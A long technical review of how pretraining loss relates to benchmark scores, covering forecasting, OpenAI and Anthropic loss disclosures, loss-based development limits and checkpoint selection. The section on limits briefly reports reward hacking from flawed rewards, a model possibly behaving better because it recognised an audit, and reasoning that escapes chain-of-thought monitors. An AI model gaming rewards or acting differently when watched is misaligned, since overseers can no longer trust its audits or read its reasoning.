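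Their curves relate one loss to another, and they hold even on a test where the model never does better than guessing. So the data largely determines which task loss corresponds to a given general loss, but converting task loss to accuracy remains a separate problem.

Some changes to the training data leave the relationship between loss and task score unchanged. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters, some on repeated passes over the data and others on paraphrases. On each task, the scores of all the models fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss.

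The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between pretraining corpora. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, models trained on the RedPajama corpus did better on the CoQA reading test than C4-trained models with the same loss. When they measured the same models' loss on programming languages instead, the C4-trained models seemed better, although the CoQA scores had not changed.

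An average loss can also hide groups of users for whom a model improves more slowly. Held and colleagues trained 255 models and tracked the ratio of losses between kinds of text as compute increased. Gaps between academic subjects in MMLU narrowed. But the gap between American English and written English from Nigeria and Sri Lanka widened by 0.3% to 0.9% with each tenfold increase in compute, while the gap for Canada shrank. On one training corpus, the gaps for Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but by 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs) they were about 5% and 2%, respectively. Countries with more English-speaking internet users tended to improve faster. A developer with users in Nigeria therefore has reason to fit a separate curve to Nigerian text.

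### A proof that lower loss helps classification

Theory gives a reason to expect some link between loss and task performance. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, observe that many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. For example, one can decide whether a film review is positive by appending "This movie is" and comparing the probabilities of next words such as "good" and "boring".

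More generally, give every word in the vocabulary a weight, multiply each weight by the word's next-word probability, and classify the text by the sign of the total. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if this works with the true probabilities p, with an average classification loss of at most τ and no weight larger than B in absolute value. A model has probabilities q instead, and the basic argument runs as follows:

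1. For one review, replacing p with q changes the total by at most B × Σ|q − p|, which Pinsker's inequality limits to B√(2 KL).
2. Averaged over reviews, the change is at most B√(2ε), where ε is the model's average excess loss on the next word after a review.
3. The classification loss changes by no more than the total does, so it is at most τ + B√(2ε).

To halve the added term, a developer has to cut the excess loss to a quarter. But the guarantee is too weak to forecast a score. If the indicative words have about 10% of the probability, B needs to be around 10. With an excess of 0.01 nats, the added term is then 1.41, which is more than the hinge loss of 1 for a classifier that always outputs zero. With an excess of 0.0001 nats, the added term is 0.14. If film reviews are rare in the corpus, the excess loss on them can also be much higher than the average.

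### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

The proof concerns only a model's output probabilities. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) show that two networks with nearly the same loss can differ in how useful their internal representations are. The researchers generated text with known random processes, including an artificial grammar, so they could compute the entropy floor and train models almost down to it. Like BERT, the models predict hidden words. To score a task, they usually trained a linear classifier on the network's representations, for example to identify a grammatical category in the sentence.

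They found three ways to change the scores while the loss stayed almost the same:

- Longer training: after the loss had levelled off, accuracy kept rising, by 1.6 points on the grammar text and 4.0 points on text from another process.
- Larger networks: accuracy rose by between 2.0 and 6.9 points, depending on the kind of text.
- A different training objective: they added a term designed to harm the task without raising the pretraining loss.

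The next table shows how the harmful term affects two grammar tasks. It also includes a hypothetical "lookup table" that represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Harmful term added | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

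The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst scores. A linear classifier did better with an ordinary network's representations than with the true probabilities, so the proof by Saunshi and colleagues cannot fully explain why pretraining helps.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They measure it by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. At a minimum, adding random noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter raises the loss by about σ²/2 times the trace, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the model with the harmful term. As network size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose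 from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Liu and colleagues also explain why training would find flat minima. Text is unpredictable, so even at the lowest possible loss each batch has a nonzero gradient and the parameters keep moving. They prove that, for stochastic gradient descent with a small step size, this movement gradually carries the parameters towards settings with the same loss but a smaller trace. A larger network can reproduce any smaller one, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat.

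The proof that flatness helps with a task covers only a toy language of matching brackets. The flattest solution in that language counts brackets with two units, while a sharper one reaches the same loss by combining many random features.

The experiments show that models with equal loss can differ in usefulness, but they provide little evidence of how often this matters in practice. The models were not autoregressive, the text was artificial, and the losses were much closer to the minimum possible than developers reach with real text. The theorem also concerns plain gradient descent, while the experiments used the AdamW optimiser. Liu and colleagues found the differences through further training on the models' representations. Two models with identical output probabilities would respond identically to any prompt, so the result is more relevant to predicting performance after further training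 than to predicting a base model's prompted scores.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that models of different sizes, trained with the same corpus, tokeniser and architecture, performed equally well on various tasks when their pretraining loss was the same. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a specific threshold.

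Such thresholds can result from the scoring method. If all ten tokens of an answer must be right, a per-token accuracy of 50% gives 0.1% correct answers, 80% gives 11% and 95% gives 60%, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. But Du, Zeng and colleagues also report thresholds with continuous scores, and conclude that extrapolating from models with higher losses is not enough to predict these abilities.

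Models with equal loss can therefore have equal scores even on tasks where forecasting fails. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this link between loss and scores the perplexity-capability correspondence. They assume it holds and mainly study the first step, predicting the loss. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 hyperparameter settings per size, and needed 256 settings to get an accurate one. A poor forecast may thus come from poorly tuned small models.

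*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around thresholds by making tasks easier with hints, such as part of a worked solution. Accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, even in models that score near zero without one. The method fits a single curve to accuracy as a function of compute and hint size, then uses it to forecast accuracy without hints. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, it predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times more compute on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs reference solutions, and the GSM8K forecast also needed a stronger model to supply the hints. Small models that score near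 zero can therefore still provide information useful for forecasting, though this method forecasts from compute rather than loss.

### When a forecast is usable

A developer can use a loss-based forecast if the large model will have the same pretraining data, tokeniser, model family and evaluation format as the small ones. The data and the format mattered most in the experiments above. The tokeniser and model family usually had small effects, but not always, so keeping them fixed is an easy precaution. Models from different companies rarely meet these conditions.

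The small models should also score clearly above chance on the task. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, fit their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Forecasting methods have been tested less on harder tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier scaling-law methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

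The best available check is to leave out the largest trained model, forecast its score from the smaller ones, and compare that with its actual score. If the forecast misses by 4 points, a predicted gain of 2 points for the next model is not a good reason to pay for the run. The error will probably be larger for a model much further beyond the fitted range. After a change in the data mixture, the developer should train a few small models on the new mixture and fit the curve again.

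## Comparing frontier models by their pretraining loss

Reliable forecasts require models to share training data and a tokeniser, which models from different companies rarely do. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki still wants companies to compare their models by loss. His post and the reply from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, both from late 2026, revealed loss figures that the two companies had kept private. Capability scores exist for many of the same models, so the figures also show how closely loss and capability correlate.

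### The case for a shared yardstick

Pachocki starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. He argues that most techniques in modern AI use the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. On this view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly draw out abilities that the base model already has, so developers should track the quality of the predictor.

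His figures come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which is not on the internet and so should not be in the training data. OpenAI has relied on such code for some time. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on remarks by that model's developers, quotes one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code).

The table shows the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026).

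| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, on which OpenAI built its later o-series models |
| below 0.8 | Models from 2026 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| about 0.76 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

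As the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 nats per token, the geometric mean probability of the actual next token rose from 37% to 47%. That seems a small change for such different systems. Pachocki suggests that small reductions close to the unknown entropy floor might bring large gains. An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the floor were 0.50, the newer model would have removed 11% of Astra's excess loss above the floor, but if it were 0.70, 48%.

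Loss has some practical advantages over benchmarks. It summarises broad ability in one number, it stays informative once models get nearly every benchmark question right, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also hopes it can give early warning of abilities that have no test. But the abilities in the table were matched to loss levels only after the models existed. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Developers who see loss fall may therefore expect new abilities without knowing which ones.

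### The faster fall since early 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the loss fell by 0.022 nats per token a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. On this text, an improvement of 0.05 nats per token would have taken more than two years at the earlier rate but about four months at the later one. METR has also given a range of four to ten times for the speed-up, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

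If compute grows by the same factor every year, the usual curve L = E + A/Cᵃ implies that loss falls by less each year. The acceleration therefore needs an explanation, and several are possible.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation, without claiming that it is certainly right.

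AI assistance is another possible explanation. Pachocki reports that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and he thinks an avalanche of advances could follow as early as 2027. The timing fits, but we can't distinguish AI's contribution from that of human researchers using the loss curve alone.

The acceleration could also be partly a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 2% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.886 per old token, and the uncorrected figures would omit most of a year's progress at the earlier rate. This could make the line before 2026 too flat, but it could not produce a fall among later models that share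 a tokeniser.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, lists the losses of Anthropic's models. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The second rate would be lower without the unreleased models. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and suggests that this difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was unusually flat beforehand. That fits gw's account, but it does not rule out a general acceleration on top of the catching up.

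### Capability scores at the same loss

Kaplan compares the losses with AECI scores to show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning the loss does not reflect. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI.

The index combines results from many benchmarks, so it can place models on one scale even if they didn't all take the same tests. It works rather like the scoring of an exam whose questions differ in difficulty. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark gets a difficulty number. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between the two, and a program finds the numbers that best reproduce the observed scores. An invented benchmark might have the curve

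expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−0.1 × (capability − 140))).

A model with a capability of 127 would then score 21%, and one with a capability of 149 would score 71%. The size of a point depends on the assumed curve and the choice of benchmarks, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may not be the same increase in ability as a ten-point gain at the top.

The table gives losses and AECI scores from 机器之心.

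| Model | Loss on the developer's own code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
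| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnet models differ by more than 10 points at the same loss, and Opus 5.5 slightly outscores the August internal model despite having a higher loss.

These results fit a distinction between the base model and the finished system. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both conventional chat models, without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. The order reverses only when the models being compared also differ in post-training. A finished system also depends on its software, which Raschka calls the harness and describes as letting the model apply its knowledge. He still finds it striking how well loss correlates with perceived performance.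 The table supports this for wide gaps in loss, since every model with a much lower loss than its predecessors from the same company also scores much higher.

The Claude losses are lower than the OpenAI losses because each company used its own code, so they don't show that Claude predicts better. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Even comparing the slopes requires care. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141, over three times the fall of 0.042 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, but as a share of the starting loss, the two falls are almost equal, at 16% and 15%. Without a common test text, it is safer to compare when each curve bends than how steep it is. The AECI scores are also hard to compare, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

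### Why the two measures sped up at different times

The loss and the capability indices also differ on when progress accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four metrics, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task.

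In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist breaks the ECI trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while its pretraining loss was nearly flat. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same gain from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's doubling would be weak evidence that AI assistance had sped up research.

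The pattern reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index changed trend. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a 5 December note, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, as well as in how well they predict a single one. Better use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and both indices allow flexible use of output tokens.

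Suppose a company's index rises by 13 points a year. In the first period, 10 points come from better use of output tokens and 3 from lower loss. In the second period, the shares are reversed. The loss curve then has a sharp break, but the index continues in a straight line. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. Researchers could test it by giving every model the same small budget of output tokens and checking whether a break appears in 2026.

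### A regression on open-weight models

Neither company's record contains enough models to separate the two sources of progress statistically. Ivanov therefore used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. His sample consists of 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, he measured the loss of the base model on new text, corrected for the tokeniser, and fitted a linear formula:

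ECI = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date).

Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variance in ECI. The fitted c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula therefore predicts that a model will score 6.9 points higher than one with the same base loss released a year earlier. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so scores at fixed loss rose 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

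Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. It may not, because developers under a limit would move people and computing power into post-training, and scores at fixed loss could then rise faster than they did when developers could also improve pretraining. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with their introduction. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in less than a year, several times Ivanov's rate, with almost no change in loss. Release date is also a proxy for everything that improved with time, so the 6.9 points may not come from post-training alone.

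Ord pointed out that OpenAI's figures could exaggerate the progress of newer models, because they measure loss on code and newer models train on more code. Ivanov's regression gave much the same headline result for loss on code, web text and miscellaneous material, which makes the objection less worrying for comparisons across a wide range of models. OpenAI's loss might still have fallen more slowly on other text, since any one company could have shifted its data mixture towards code.

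### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki also proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. A company would cross each limit only after reaching a safety milestone, such as better tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought).

The obvious alternative is a limit on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already set a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations. But Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan objects to using loss alone, but he considers it a much better indicator of capability than the compute of a single run, because algorithms have improved so quickly.

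First, such a limit would stop the wrong models. A threshold of 0.89 on OpenAI's code would have delayed GPT-4.5 until the milestone, but not the more capable o3.

The limit would also be easy to evade, because a developer could report a worse loss without giving up much. Developers normally reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do this. They could add other terms to the training objective, or switch to text diffusion, which doesn't train on next-token loss. They could even leave a mismatch between the formats of the training and test text. If such a mismatch multiplied the probability of every actual token by 0.95, a loss of 0.761 would become 0.812, reversing about four months of progress at the 2026 rate. Ivanov gives an extreme case: banning the letter Z from a model's output would make its perplexity infinite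 without limiting how capable it could be.

Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so these changes need not hurt sales. To lower a capability score, a developer would have to either make the product worse or report a false score, and Kaplan expects auditors to detect false reports more easily. An auditor with access to the weights could probably also detect the crudest manipulations of the loss by briefly training the model on text in the test format and checking whether the loss drops sharply.

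Kaplan also worries that a limit would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks would be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's post, that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. As evidence of the danger, Kaplan reports misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that entered post-training at the same time. The scores (lower is better) fell as the base models got stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic also runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score by unwanted means.

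Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. Lower loss also carries a risk, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch, but he gives no measurement showing that they improve as fast.

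Anthropic proposes to keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after post-training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days before using a new internal model for capabilities research. Scores taken after post-training are harder to fake and closer to what users get, but they are available later than the loss, after the company has built the model that the limit was meant to delay.

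## Choosing a checkpoint for later training

A developer has to choose which base model to post-train before any post-training scores exist. The candidates may come from separate runs or be checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at different points in one run. Developers usually choose the candidate with the lowest loss. This can fail because a model with a low average loss may still almost never produce some good answers, and because later training sometimes damages a model with a lower loss more.

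### Best-of-N sampling and coverage

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt, scores them and returns the best one. If a program can check the answers, the method succeeds whenever at least one of the N is correct, so its success rate is Pass@N. If each sample has a 0.01 probability of being correct, the method succeeds 63% of the time with 100 samples and 95% with 300. If that probability is 0.0001, it succeeds only 1% of the time with 100 samples.

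Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards has a similar requirement. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely, so it learns nothing from a problem when every answer is wrong.

Chen and colleagues measure how well a model p̂ is placed for this with the coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that p(answer | prompt) / p̂(answer | prompt) ≥ N,

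where the prompt and answer come from the data distribution p. Despite the name, lower is better, because Cov_N is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least N times too rare. In logarithms, the condition is ln(p/p̂) ≥ ln N. The KL divergence is the mean of this log ratio, and Cov_N is its upper tail.

Two models with the same mean KL divergence can need very different amounts of extra sampling to make up for their errors. Consider two hypothetical models, each with a KL divergence of 1 nat per answer. Model 1 gives every answer 1/2.7 of its probability under the data distribution and puts the rest on gibberish. Model 2 matches the data on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it gives every answer only 1/22,000 of its probability under the data distribution. At N = 100, Cov_N is zero for Model 1 and 10% for Model 2. Drawing about three times as many samples makes up for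 Model 1's error, while Model 2 would need tens of thousands of times as many on a tenth of the prompts.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed, as long as the data distribution contains good answers. They do not know the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed. Coverage of whole answers is also stricter than many tasks require, because a model may reach the right result through reasoning worded differently from the data.

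### What a KL divergence guarantees about coverage

For any N above e, the KL divergence limits the coverage profile:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e).

To prove the bound, let r = p/p̂. Under the data distribution, the average of ln r is the KL divergence and the average of 1/r is at most 1, so the average of ln r − 1 + 1/r is at most the KL divergence. This expression is never negative, and it exceeds ln(N/e) whenever r is at least N. For N > e, the probability that r is at least N is therefore at most the KL divergence divided by ln(N/e).

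With a sequence-level KL of 1 nat, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% requires ln(N/e) = 10, so N is e¹¹, or about 60,000. For 5%, N is about 1.3 billion. In general, the bound can't be improved much. At N = 22,000, Model 2 has a failure rate of 10%, close to the bound of 11%.

At 10 nats, a 10% failure rate would need about 7 × 10⁴³ samples. The excess loss of Qwen3-0.6B on a news article is at least several hundred nats, so the bound is not useful for long texts.

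### Why maximum likelihood can still cover well

Maximum likelihood often achieves much better coverage than this bound suggests. In the earlier example, an outcome with a true probability of 0.01 does not appear in 100 observations, so its estimated probability is zero and the KL divergence is infinite. Yet Cov_N is only 0.01 for every N, because the model covers every other outcome. With many more observations, the outcome almost certainly appears often enough for its estimated probability to be at least half the true value, and then the model underestimates no outcome by more than a factor of two. In both cases the failure rate is at most roughly 1 divided by the number of observations, up to a factor that depends on the required confidence.

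The main theorem of Chen and colleagues extends this to general families of models. Like the length-free theorem of Foster and colleagues, it assumes independent training examples, exact maximisation of the likelihood and realisability, meaning that some candidate matches the data distribution exactly. Let m be the number of examples, and let R(α) be the number of representative models needed so that every candidate's log probability for every answer is within α of some representative's. Then for N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

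Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) × [ln R(ε)/m + ε] + [ln R(c ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/m,

where c is a small constant and ε can be any positive number. Raising N from 10 to 10,000 divides the first part by four. The second part also tends to shrink, because a coarser tolerance requires fewer representatives. Text length matters only if it increases R. General bounds on the KL divergence, by contrast, carry a factor for the largest possible log ratio, which can grow in proportion to length. This is the sense in which coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy. The theorem of Foster and colleagues also implies a bound on coverage, but one that does not improve as N grows.

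Log-likelihood heavily penalizes a model that gives some examples far too little probability. Suppose a candidate model assigns 1% of a million training examples at most a thousandth of their true probability. On those examples, its log-likelihood is at least 69,000 nats lower than the true distribution's. To score higher than the true distribution overall, it would have to gain more than that on the other examples by chance, which is very unlikely unless the family of candidates is enormous.

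Real training does not meet the bound's assumptions. When no candidate matches the data, the bound may also depend on the smallest KL divergence any candidate can reach. For a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of plain gradient descent can leave the model with a failure rate that grows with text length. They also prove that rescaling each step by the size of the gradient removes this dependence.

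### When the loss improves and coverage gets worse

Chen and colleagues also built a task in which loss and coverage diverge. A small transformer had to find a path through a layered graph that had four valid paths. For each graph, the training data used only one of the four, chosen by a rule about odd and even node numbers. In 90% of graphs, the path used odd nodes in odd layers and even nodes in even layers, and in the other 10% it was the reverse. Which rule applied could be worked out from the prompt, but only through a calculation too hard for the model to learn at that stage.

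The KL divergence kept falling during fine-tuning on this mixture, but coverage improved at first and then worsened, so the best checkpoint for large N came partway through. To see why, suppose that in a simplified version of the task, a model has learned both rules but cannot determine which one applies.

| Probability on common rule / rare rule | KL (nats) | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% | 99.6% |
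| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 82% | 95.7% |

Training moves the model towards the second row, which is calibrated and has the lower loss. But in a tenth of the graphs the model now produces the correct path ten times too rarely, and it solves fewer graphs when given eight attempts at each. The experiment was designed to produce this conflict, so it does not show how often it occurs in ordinary pretraining.

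### Selecting a checkpoint by tournament

Nobody can compute Cov_N for real text, because p is unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the candidates with one another. For each candidate and each rival, the developer computes the share of held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the candidate does. A candidate's score is the largest of its shares, and the developer chooses the candidate with the lowest score. Here is an invented example with N = 100.

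| Candidate | Loss per answer (nats) | Against A | Against B | Against C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 | – | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| B | 20.3 | 0.5% | – | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| C | 21.0 | 2.5% | 3.0% | – | 3.0% |

Candidate A has the lowest loss, but B wins the tournament because comparing it with any rival reveals few answers to which B gives almost no probability. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked checkpoints with better Pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

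The method has a guarantee that holds even if no candidate matches the data. With N = 10,000, for example, the selected candidate's Cov at one million is at most a constant times the sum of the best candidate's Cov at 100, an allowance of 0.01, and a sampling error that shrinks as the held-out set grows.

Long answers make the tournament less informative. Over 1,000 tokens, a difference of only 0.0046 nats per token changes an answer's probability by a factor of 100, so a candidate with a slightly higher loss may lose on most answers for that reason alone. Using short answers or a much larger N avoids this.

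### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Coverage describes what a base model can already produce, not how its parameters will respond to further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) examined that response using public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on a set of assistant conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

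Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It appeared in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, but not in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion. The effect also depended on the task. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, its image score did not fall with longer pretraining, though some of its language scores did.

The explanation involves the flatness of the minimum. If fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance d, the pretraining loss rises by about

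½ × d² × (curvature of the loss in that direction).

Suppose an early checkpoint has a loss of 2.50 that fine-tuning raises by 0.05, while a later one has a loss of 2.45 that fine-tuning raises by 0.15. After fine-tuning, the later checkpoint has the higher loss, at 2.60 against 2.55. Springer and colleagues found this pattern in models with 15 to 90 million parameters. Random noise of a fixed size raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more tokens, and beyond some point the larger increase outweighed their lower starting perplexity.

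Later OLMo-1B checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as token count, because developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of the training steps, during a run. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reproduces the greater forgetting in later checkpoints but attributes it to this decay rather than to token count alone. Their clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of the run. The model's sensitivity to noise was flat until the decay began, then rose sharply, and forgetting increased at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Token count probably matters too, because Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in all of their small models and still found that longer training increased sensitivity.

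*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by leaving out the decay. It compares the result on each measure with the best of several decaying schedules.

| Model trained without decay | Validation loss | Base model's scores | Scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
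| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |

In every row, the model with the higher loss did better after fine-tuning. The gains are small, and the 0.3-point gain could easily be noise, but the higher-loss models also did better when Yano and colleagues added a further stage of training on selected data. These results are stronger evidence against choosing by loss than the OLMo-1B result, because their models differed only in the schedule, whereas the public OLMo-1B checkpoints differed in both token count and learning rate.

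Developers can also train for flatness directly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2025 study, tests an optimiser that lowers the loss at the worst nearby parameter setting. In a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on code then raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, for the same result on code. The advantage remained when the base models being compared had equal loss. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, but using it only for a final 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B still cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

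The damage from overtraining also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate that still learns the new task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less degradation when the developer moves gradually from pretraining text to instruction data, or keeps some pretraining text in the mix. So a checkpoint that looks overtrained under one fine-tuning recipe may be the best choice under another.

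### Pretraining losses designed for reinforcement learning

Another option is to change the pretraining loss. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that next-token training is a special case of reinforcement learning. In this case, the model samples one token and receives a reward of 1/q if it matches the actual next token and zero otherwise, where q is the model's probability for that token. Because the model samples the actual token with probability q, the factors q and 1/q cancel, and the average update is exactly the gradient of ln q(actual token).

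Wu and colleagues replace this reward with

(1/q) raised to the power (1 − q)^β.

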